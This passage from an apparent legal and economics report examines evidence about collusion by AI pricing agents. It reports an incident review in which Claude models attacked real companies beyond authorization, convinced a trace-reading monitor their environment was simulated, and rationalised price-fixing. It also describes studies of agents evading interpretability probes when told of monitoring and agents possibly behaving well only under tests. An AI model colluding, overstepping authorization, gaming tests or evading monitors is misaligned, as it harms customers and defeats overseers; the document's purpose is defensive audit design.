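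Korbak and colleagues are more hopeful in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They argue that a model has to write down intermediate steps to complete a sufficiently hard task, and that a monitor can read those steps. They also call this opportunity fragile, because further training can change how a model writes. By their reasoning, a trace should reveal more about a plan to punish a rival over many weeks than about a decision to match a price, which takes little thought.

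### A developer that withdrew its first explanation

In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In its investigation, Anthropic found that the models' reasoning traces regularly described the internet as a simulation, and it concluded that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise.

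Anthropic withdrew this conclusion in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In the new assessment, Anthropic used three methods in addition to reading the traces, and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Investigators stopped the recorded run partway and asked the model questions, and its answers depended heavily on the wording. When they asked whether it was authorized to attack the company, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had given the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A bookseller who asks her agent whether it colluded should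 expect the answer to depend just as much on how she words the question.

Investigators also edited the record and reran the model from the edited point. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Just before the point where it committed to this plan, investigators inserted evidence that the internet was real. The share of traces acknowledging that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

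By contrast, what an internal research model wrote in its reasoning clearly influenced what it did. The model had stopped attacking a company after recognising its name, but when investigators reran that moment, it backed off only 5.5 per cent of the time. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the company was real, it backed off every time, and when the sentence described a simulation, it never did. A court therefore cannot assume either that reasoning traces determine a model's actions or that they have no effect on them, because this may differ between models from the same developer.

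Anthropic also looked at the models' internal activity, partly with a tool that translates it into ordinary sentences. Mythos 5's reasoning trace explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of those the tool produced a sentence indicating that the surroundings were real. Anthropic calls this only weak evidence of a mismatch, since the tool can make things up. Anthropic built the model and had full access to it but could not establish with confidence what it "believed", so a bookseller who rents her agent from a supplier is unlikely to do better.

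Anthropic trusts traces and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also tested a trace-reading monitor on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitor caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Traces can therefore be good evidence of misconduct but poor evidence of its absence. In a separate business test, another Claude model talked itself into fixing prices after earlier calling the practice unethical.

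### What an outsider could check

Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the quotations and judge whether the model ignored obvious evidence. An outsider would need the same version of the model to repeat the edited runs, and would need its internal activity, which Anthropic controls, to repeat the interpretability work. Anthropic also relied on language models to classify most of the results and could not check all of their decisions by hand.

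To allow a fuller check, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and employees for eight weeks, which the two could extend, and allowed employees to share confidential information. Before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found a fourth incident while assembling transcripts for it. The incident was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed.

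Anthropic's conclusions are also more credible because they were embarrassing to the company, which replaced an explanation that excused its models with one that did not. A seller benefits from reporting that her own agent is innocent, so a court should ask her for at least as much outside access as Anthropic offered.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small program that classifies a model's internal activity without relying on what the model writes. As a language model produces text, each of its layers generates a long list of numbers called activations. To build a probe for collusion, researchers:

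1. record the activations of agents that they know are colluding and of agents that they know are honest;
2. train a simple classifier to weight the numbers so that colluders get high scores and honest agents get low ones;
3. set a threshold that few honest agents exceed;
4. score new agents and flag those above the threshold.

Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as its AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

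*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) applied this method to groups of agents built on four open-weight models, using the activations at the end of each agent's public messages. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) report in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that its probes had a near-perfect AUROC. They also describe 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes detected lies by a single model with few false alarms but also reacted to honest text about deception.

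### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

Mohsin and Rahman noticed a flaw in the tests of collusion probes. All the colluding agents and none of the honest ones had received an instruction to collude, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction, without detecting whether the agent acted on it.

To separate the two, Mohsin and Rahman set up committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. One option was fair, and some agents received a secret instruction to push the other. In other runs, agents received the same instruction with a note that they had decided to refuse. A probe built by the published method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). When they added refusers to the honest examples in its training, the AUROC rose to 1.00. But it dropped to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages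 from the model's input and rescored the same public messages. The retrained probe also raised an alarm in 59 per cent of the runs in which agents received the instruction to collude but did not act on it.

The researchers trained another probe on agents that had all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. Its AUROC was still 0.73 after they removed the instruction, so the activations do contain some information about the decision itself. But the probe was not yet a practical detector, because at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1 per cent of honest runs, it caught only 45 per cent of attempts to collude. Adding more examples of agents that joined the scheme did not help.

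A probe that detects instructions adds little if the seller has kept her agent's prompts, because the judge can read them. It could be more useful if an intruder inserted the instruction, or if someone trained a collusive goal into the model. Mohsin and Rahman tested the case of training by fine-tuning agents on colluders' replies, with no instruction to collude in any prompt. At its original threshold, the probe trained on instructed agents flagged every run with the fine-tuned agents, but also 21 to 28 per cent of the honest runs. The probe trained on decisions flagged no honest runs, but only 14 per cent of the runs with fine-tuned agents.

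Pricing agents that reach high prices on their own are harder still to judge, because nobody told or trained them to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on records from another study, in which agents began colluding without instruction and discussed it openly. The probe did no better than guessing, while a program that counted words in the messages had an AUROC of 0.89. Mohsin and Rahman consider it an open question whether probes can detect collusion that a model develops by itself.

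Probes would also miss the agreement in Northtown, where each agent obeys an instruction such as "never charge less than $12". An honest shop might use the same instruction to cover its costs. A probe could correctly find no collusive goal in either agent even though the managers had fixed the price.

### How much a clean result should count

Even a good tool sometimes misses collusion, so the value of a clean result depends on how often the tool misses it. In the invented example of 1,000 markets, the shared-data trigger caught 60 coordinated markets and 45 independent ones, so an agreement was 57 per cent likely in a market it caught. Suppose an examiner has a tool that flags 80 per cent of colluding agents and 10 per cent of competing ones, and that agents collude in the coordinated markets and compete in the others.

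The tool stays silent in 12 of the 60 coordinated markets and, on average, in 40.5 of the 45 independent ones. Coordinated markets therefore make up 12 of the 52.5 silent cases, so silence reduces the probability of an agreement from 57 to about 23 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, using a likelihood ratio for silence of 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22.

| Colluding agents flagged | Competing agents flagged | Probability of an agreement if the tool is silent | Probability if it raises an alarm |
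|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 23% | 91% |
| 45% | 1% | 43% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 57% | 57% |

The second row uses the rates Mohsin and Rahman measured for the probe trained on decisions, assuming they also hold for pricing. An alarm from that probe would be powerful evidence for customers, but the absence of an alarm would help the seller much less, because the probe misses more than half of the colluders. If the seller had to disprove an agreement by clear and convincing evidence, she would need to bring the probability of an agreement below about a third, which the first tool would do but the second would not. The third tool cannot distinguish the two kinds of agent, so its result does not change the probability.

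These figures also assume that the seller reports the result whatever it is. Suppose she can try five versions of the first tool, with independent errors, and shows the court only one that flagged nothing. At least one version would miss a colluding agent 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and nearly every competing agent would get at least one clean result. The probability of an agreement would then fall only to about 47 per cent, but a judge who did not know about the other four versions would think it was 23 per cent.

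### A checklist for the judge

A seller who claims to have looked inside her agent should be able to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The examiner tested the method on agents known to collude and agents known to compete | The method may respond to an instruction, a topic or the length of a message |
| The examiner states how often the method misses collusion of the kind at issue | Nobody can tell whether silence means anything |
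| The examiner used the model version, instructions and kind of data behind the disputed prices | Accuracy measured on one agent may not hold for another |
| The examiner changed what the method detects and checked whether the prices changed too | The method may have found something that had no influence on the price |
| An independent examiner chose the method in advance and reported every result | The seller can keep trying until a test clears her |

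The agents known to compete should include some that resemble colluders. In Mohsin and Rahman's experiment, a program with no access to the model told colluders from ordinary honest agents with an AUROC of 0.883, using only message length, speaking order and similar details. It did little better than guessing at telling colluders from refusers. For pricing, suitable comparisons would be agents that match a rival's price because their own costs have changed, and agents that read about price-fixing but do not take part in it.

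Small changes in the setting can also make a threshold less accurate. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee task and a software review task, a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms instead gave 2.5 per cent in one direction and 4 per cent in the other. Agents that knew about the monitoring were harder to catch. One version of the detector caught 87 per cent of attempts normally, 71 per cent when the researchers told all the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, and 55 per cent when they also told the colluders to evade it. The judge should therefore ask whether the seller's instructions mentioned monitoring.

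To test whether the pattern their probe responds to contributes to collusion, Mohsin and Rahman erased it while the colluders were writing. The colluders' success rate fell from 41 to 26 per cent, while erasing a random pattern made almost no difference. Adding the pattern to refusers did not make them collude, so the pattern contributed to collusion but could not produce it alone. An examiner could run a similar test on a pricing agent by suppressing the suspicious pattern and measuring whether its prices fell. With a reasoning trace, the examiner could replace a sentence and let the agent choose again, as Anthropic did.

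The requirement for an independent examiner is hard to meet because a probe needs the model's activations. A seller who rents a closed model over the internet cannot obtain them, so only the supplier can run the test or let someone else do so. If several rivals use the same supplier, the supplier may be a defendant too. The court could appoint an expert to work on the supplier's premises, which would also protect the model from being copied.

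### Getting the evidence into an American court

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a party offering expert testimony must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the judge or jury, and that it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Rule-makers added the "more likely than not" wording in 2023 because many courts had been leaving doubts about reliability for the jury to weigh. The bookseller must therefore show that her interpretability method is reliable before it can count in her favour, even if the customers have the burden of proving the agreement. Customers who offer an incriminating probe result must meet the same standard.

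Rule 702 applies when an expert uses an AI tool to reach a conclusion. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that it is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. For example, the bookseller might offer a printout in which a judge model rates her agent as innocent, and call as a witness an employee who only ran the model.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the same four tests to such evidence. The revised draft that Furman presents would usually require an expert to explain how the system works, with exceptions for other convincing proof. Under its explanatory note, judges would ask whether the process has been validated in similar circumstances, what records the system keeps and deletes, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have had access. These questions overlap heavily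 with the checklist for pricing agents.

The note also says that when nobody can explain an AI process, the judge should in most cases find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by describing how the developer trained the system and presenting validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a sensible rule for probes, because it requires measuring how often the classifier is wrong about agents like the seller's without requiring anyone to explain its every weight.

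The rule may never take effect. After the advisory committee declined to advance it, the committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer. A symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from LCJ, a lawyers' group. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

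A pricing statute could let a seller use a trace or a probe to rebut a presumption only if an expert testifies to the method's miss rate and the customers' expert has had the same access to the model. If either condition is not met, the trace would still prove what the agent wrote, and the judge could compare it with the prices the agent set, but it should not count as proof of why the agent set them.

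## Auditing the agent's behaviour

A seller can also defend her pricing agent without explaining why it chose its prices, by showing that it priced as an independent competitor would, charging whatever earned the most given its rival's prices. An auditor can check this from sales records by measuring regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned at different prices if its rival's had stayed the same. An agent that takes every profitable chance to undercut has almost no regret, whatever its reasoning trace contains.

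### The price of not undercutting

In the standard pricing game, where each unit costs $1, suppose both booksellers charge $1.70. Each sells about 43.5 units and earns $30.4 per period. If one cut her price to $1.57 while the other stayed at $1.70, she would sell 56.4 units and earn about $32.1. Her regret is therefore about $1.7 per period. If both charged the competitive price of $1.473, her regret would be zero.

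An auditor has to measure regret precisely, because it can be small even when customers overpay a lot. At $1.70 the booksellers capture about 71 per cent of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, but each one's regret is less than 6 per cent of her profit.

The result also depends on the seller's costs, which the auditor may not know. A seller with higher costs gains less from each extra sale, so she has less reason to undercut.

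| Unit cost the auditor assumes | Most profitable reply to $1.70 | Regret per period at $1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $1.57 | $1.72 |
| $1.10 | $1.62 | $0.66 |
| $1.20 | $1.67 | $0.09 |
| $1.26 | $1.70 | $0.00 |

A price of $1.70 would be the bookseller's best reply if her unit cost were $1.26. If the auditor fails any seller whose regret exceeds $0.50, she fails when her cost cannot be above $1.10 but passes when it might be $1.20, so the audit needs a credible upper limit on costs. A bookseller's wholesale invoices would provide most of the evidence for that limit, but the cost of filling one more hotel room is easier to dispute.

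### What counts as plausible non-collusion

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) turned this idea into a formal audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*. They call a seller plausibly non-collusive if, for at least one cost in a range the regulator accepts, her average regret shrinks towards zero over time. They say "plausibly" because a seller can still pass by acting as though her costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues accept this because people who set prices themselves can do the same.

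The definition depends only on the seller's own conduct. If her rival charges the cartel price of $1.925 and she replies with $1.66, she has almost no regret and passes, while the rival fails. This makes the audit suitable for a rebuttal, since an honest seller cannot control anyone else's software.

Sellers may also use what they know about demand. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays, and nobody should treat that as collusion. The audit allows for this by using calibrated regret. For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether a different price would have earned more on the occasions when the seller charged it.

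A simpler test would check only whether one fixed price would have earned the seller more than the prices she charged. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass it. On a scale where no customer would pay more than 1, she charges 0.30 to customers she recognises as unwilling to pay much, and matches her rival's inflated price of 0.66 for everyone else. No single price would have earned her more. But she would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever she charged 0.66, and calibrated regret detects this. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* proves that two sellers with inflated prices can also pass the simpler test when neither has special knowledge of demand.

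### How the audit works

The auditor needs a record of each period with the price charged, the quantity sold and the probability with which the program chose each possible price. He does not need the source code or the rival's records. He does need some random variation in the seller's prices, because it reveals what she would have sold at other prices. The test then has four steps:

1. Estimate sales at every price. If the program chose $1.57 with a probability of 5 per cent, the auditor multiplies sales in the periods when it did so by 20 and counts zero for all other periods. The average is an unbiased estimate of sales at $1.57.
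2. For each price the seller used, find the replacement that would have added the most profit, and add up these gains.
3. Repeat the calculation for every cost in the accepted range and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin for statistical error and compare the result with the limit.

Because of this margin, a seller with too little data fails. Hartline and colleagues calculate how many periods are enough:

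periods = 2 × ln(2k² / α) × (k × highest price / r)² × (1 / π + 1)²

Here k is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of a wrong result, and π is the lowest probability the program gives to any price. The test passes sellers whose regret is at most r and fails those whose regret is at least 2r.

The formula counts sales as a share of potential customers, so with 100 potential customers the bookseller's regret of $1.70 becomes $0.017. Suppose she has ten possible prices up to $2 and tries each at least 1 per cent of the time. With r at $0.008 and an accepted chance of error of 5 per cent, the formula requires about a trillion periods, or two million years if she changes her price every minute.

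That number would be enough even in the least favourable market, so an ordinary audit should need far less data. But a court could not rely on the formula's guarantee for any real bookshop. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* recommends the method mainly for online markets with very frequent sales and leaves a better bound as an open problem.

Random prices also reduce the seller's profit. She can give each of ten prices an extra 1 per cent chance of being charged by picking one of them at random in one period out of ten. Halving that share would reduce the loss but require roughly four times as much data.

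### The 2025 refinement

The original test covered only sellers who tried every possible price at least some of the time. A shop that always charges $2.99 instead of $3.00 could not pass, however competitive it was. The refined version allows untried prices but makes the assumption about them that is least favourable to the seller. It assumes that a price she never tried would have sold as much as the nearest lower price she did try. If she tried nothing lower, it assumes that every customer would have bought.

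A bookseller who had only ever charged $1.70 would therefore fail the audit, because the auditor would assume that she could have sold 100 units at $1.57 and earned $57. To pass, she would have to produce evidence herself by occasionally charging lower prices and showing how little she earns at them.

If the pricing software did not record the probability of choosing each price, the auditor can estimate these probabilities from the prices the software chose over a period, provided its behaviour changes slowly.

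The refinement does not solve the problem of unknown costs, which a simulation in the same paper shows to be serious. Two Q-learning programs with unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20 competed for a million rounds. They mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the most profitable competitive outcome was 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at her true cost but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, she would fail if the auditor knew her cost and pass if he thought it might be 0.30. She had not lied, since her program used the correct cost. The paper suggests that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each industry, and that vendors log the cost each client enters.

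### What a pass or a failure proves

If the Northtown managers agreed on $1.70 and their agents charged it, both agents would have regret and should fail the audit. A pass is therefore good evidence that no agreement pushed the price above the competitive level. But it is not a complete defence under section 1, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it has no effect.

Passing the audit is also little evidence of whether sellers shared data. The audit lets sellers act on any information they have, whatever its source. Two hotels that received each other's private occupancy figures through a vendor could both respond to those figures in the most profitable way and still pass. Passing could support a hotel's claim that it set its prices independently, but it could not rebut a presumption that the hotels exchanged information.

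A failed audit is much weaker evidence of an agreement. The Southtown managers' programs might fail because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a seller who posts a high price hoping others will follow looks the same in the data as one who does not understand her market. Neither is competing well, but the second is not colluding. A court should therefore treat a failed audit as an unsuccessful rebuttal, not as new proof for the customers.

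Even a seller with low prices can fail the audit. If both booksellers charged $1.20, each would earn $9.8, but one who raised her price to $1.37 would earn $12.1. Her regret at $1.20 is therefore $2.3, which is larger than at $1.70, although her customers have nothing to complain about. Chassang and Ortner give legitimate reasons for charging so little, such as building up experience that will lower future costs. A firm may also have a legitimate reason to charge more than its best short-term price, such as a backlog of orders. A statute should count only the profit a seller gave up by not cutting her price, and let her offer a backlog as an explanation.

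*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts that programs which do not optimize will fail the audit, but argues that this does little harm because good alternatives are easy to obtain. That is a fair reason to make a shop replace its software, but not to treat the shop as a cartel member.

### Safe tests

To protect honest firms from such mistakes, Chassang and Ortner recommend "safe" tests. As data accumulate, the probability that a competing firm passes approaches 1, whatever the costs and demand in its market. A firm fails only if no plausible model of competition can explain its conduct. Chassang, Ortner and colleagues have built such tests for procurement auctions by estimating how often a firm would have won with a different bid. The protection covers firms that maximize their current profit, so a firm with mistaken beliefs about its rivals could still fail.

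Chassang and Ortner think that failing a safe test might persuade a judge to let a complaint proceed under *Twombly*, since the test would expose few honest firms to a lawsuit. They also cite research that found safe tests do not give firms new reasons to form cartels, even when cartels adapt to the tests.

A safe test is less useful to a seller who wants to show that she is not colluding. If, to use invented figures, 1 per cent of competing sellers and 30 per cent of colluding ones fail, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of collusion, but a pass has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71, and hardly changes the odds. The refined Hartline audit resolves doubts about missing data against the seller, so a pass is stronger evidence that she is competing, if the cost limit is credible. A legislature could make failing a safe test part of the trigger for a presumption, and let the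 seller rebut it by passing the stricter audit.

### Forcing a price cut

Regret measures what a seller would gain if her rival did not react, so it cannot show whether the rival would have punished her. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running simulated market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and compared the other agent's behaviour in the copy and the original.

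The agents were small language models that Tran and Yu had trained against different rivals. Some had faced a rival that copied their last price, and others a rival that often undercut them. When the agents played against copies of themselves, pairs from both groups could settle on prices of about twice their cost and earn roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. When one agent in a pair trained against the copying rival was forced to cut its price, the other ignored the cut, so the cut was profitable. In four of the nine training runs with the undercutting rival, the other agent matched the cut, and the agent that cut its price lost money.

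A regret audit would treat these pairs alike because they charge the same prices, which is right if the law is meant to protect customers from high prices. If a court wants to know whether anything deterred the agents from competing, the forced price cut is more informative. But even the agents that matched price cuts had learned to do so without any agreement. The forced-cut method also requires a market that the examiner can copy. For agents already in use, Tran and Yu suggest replicating the market or comparing similar real markets.

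### Presuming collusion until an agent is certified

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* would require a test before an agent sets any real prices. Regulators would assume that reasoning agents collude, and a firm would have to show through its agent's measured behaviour that this one does not. The position paper leaves the full design to others but sets out four principles:

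- The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass them.
- The examiner measures prices and profits and disregards what the agent writes about its intentions.
- The agent plays against varied opponents, including copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors.
- The certificate covers one fixed prompt template, and extra instructions, further training or changes to the model's internal activity make it void.

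The examiner has to look at prices as well as profits, since the DeepSeek agents told to avoid collusion combined a low profit gain with high prices. When the researchers added Wikipedia's definition of a cartel to that instruction, the average profit gain was 0.013, the same as for the agents they had altered to compete. But the instructed agents charged $2.068 on average, more than a perfect cartel would, while the altered agents charged $1.494. A certificate based on profit alone could approve both pairs. A regret audit would normally fail the instructed pair, since each agent could have earned more by charging less.

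Deciding how much a certificate should cover is harder. A narrow one might apply to a single product, prompt, price range and region, while a broad one would cover a model in many uses. The position paper finds some support for broad certificates, because its method of making agents competitive also worked at other price scales and in other model families. Tran and Yu got less encouraging results when they multiplied every price and cost by ten, which leaves the economics of the game unchanged. In six of seven set-ups with ordinary, untrained agents, the new scale changed how far prices were from the competitive level. An agent certified for $2 notebooks might therefore behave differently when it sells $20 books.

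As a presumption, the proposal is very broad. It would apply before anyone had been harmed, and it would be wrong about some agents, such as the GPT-5.4 pair that priced competitively when told to avoid collusion. It is easier to defend as a licensing rule, since a firm that failed the test would lose permission to use the agent but would not be liable for a conspiracy. The proposal covers only reasoning agents, so a firm could avoid the test by switching to a simpler program that keeps prices just as high.

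### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015, regulators discovered that Volkswagen had programmed cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a test. According to the position paper, a pricing agent might likewise compete during certification and collude afterwards. Nobody would need to program this behaviour, because a model might learn to tell a test from a real market.

The paper's own experiments hint that an agent may behave differently when it notices a test. When the researchers told DeepSeek agents that someone would monitor their behaviour, the average price fell from $1.669 to $1.619 and the profit gain from 0.442 to 0.278. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, and the experiment told the agents about the monitoring instead of testing whether they would notice it themselves.

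Reading the agent's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test would be unreliable, for the same reasons that traces are poor evidence of innocence. The position paper suggests using probes to look for signs in the model's internal activity that it recognises a test, then altering that activity so that the model acts as if it were in real use. Such a probe would need the same checks as one for collusion. A simpler precaution is to build the test from real market records and later compare the agent's test prices with those it charges customers in similar conditions. A large unexplained difference would justify suspending the certificate.

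Hartline and colleagues raise a more general objection to testing in advance. A pricing program may respond to so many combinations of data that an examiner can try only a tiny fraction of them. The real market may produce others, so passing the tests does not guarantee that the program will set competitive prices there.

Changes after certification add to the problem. A supplier may update the model, or a shop may add a sentence to the prompt. The rule that such changes void the certificate is sensible, and a log of model versions and prompts would help to enforce it. But an unchanged agent may start to charge more because a competitor has installed a similar one. The seller has broken no condition of her certificate, and only monitoring of real prices would reveal the increase.

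### Testing before use or auditing during it

A continuous audit of real sales avoids most of these difficulties. The agent has no separate test to recognise, and the audit covers whichever version of the agent set the prices. But customers may overpay for months or years before the auditor has enough data.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes a way to audit pricing programs for collusion. The auditor freezes the programs, records the price each would charge after every possible set of past prices, and draws a network with arrows showing which market situation leads to which. In Q-learning programs, some features of this network, such as how many routes pass through a single situation, were strongly correlated with profit gain. The method needs less information about the market than a regret audit does, but it suits programs with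 a few hundred possible situations better than a language model that reads a hundred periods of history.

Another option is to correct prices as the agent sets them. Chassang and Ortner propose a "pricing wrapper", a second program between the agent and the market that tracks regret. It follows the agent's recommendations while they maximize current profit and replaces them when another price would earn more. No regulator would have to approve the agent first. Given enough time, the wrapper's regret approaches zero, so agents inside such wrappers could not sustain collusion through rewards and punishments. Chassang and Ortner do not know how long this would take in a realistic market. The wrapper could also interfere with a firm that has good reasons to plan ahead.

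A regulator could also impose penalties while the agents are running. In the simulations in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a regulator imposed penalties mostly when prices had stayed above the competitive level, and the penalties declined as prices fell. A real regulator would have to estimate the competitive level.

Testing agents before use and auditing them afterwards work best together. An advance test can keep the worst agents out of the market, and an audit can catch those that passed but later charged high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that firms adopted language-model pricing too recently to produce much public data, so nobody can yet say how well test results predict real prices.

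### Who would pay

The computing for a test is cheap. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on access to OpenAI's models for their whole study, and ran open models on a shared server. Designing realistic markets, keeping them secret and replacing them regularly would cost far more. A vendor with thousands of clients could pay for certification once and include the cost in its fees. A shop that wrote its own prompt would need its own certificate, so regulators should approve templates that let shops fill in product details without getting a new one.

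Sellers should not choose their own examiner, who might favour the seller in the hope of being hired again. They could instead pay a fee to the regulator, which would appoint one. A continuous audit costs less to design, but whenever the seller's program tries a random price, she loses some profit and some customers pay more than they otherwise would.

Chassang and Ortner suggest requiring outside audits in industries that seem uncompetitive, or requiring firms in problematic markets to insure against liability for collusion. An insurer would have good reason to charge more for software that had failed a test. An audit report would make it hard for the firm to claim later that it did not know about a problem the audit found, so a firm that expects a bad result will avoid ordering an audit unless the law requires one.
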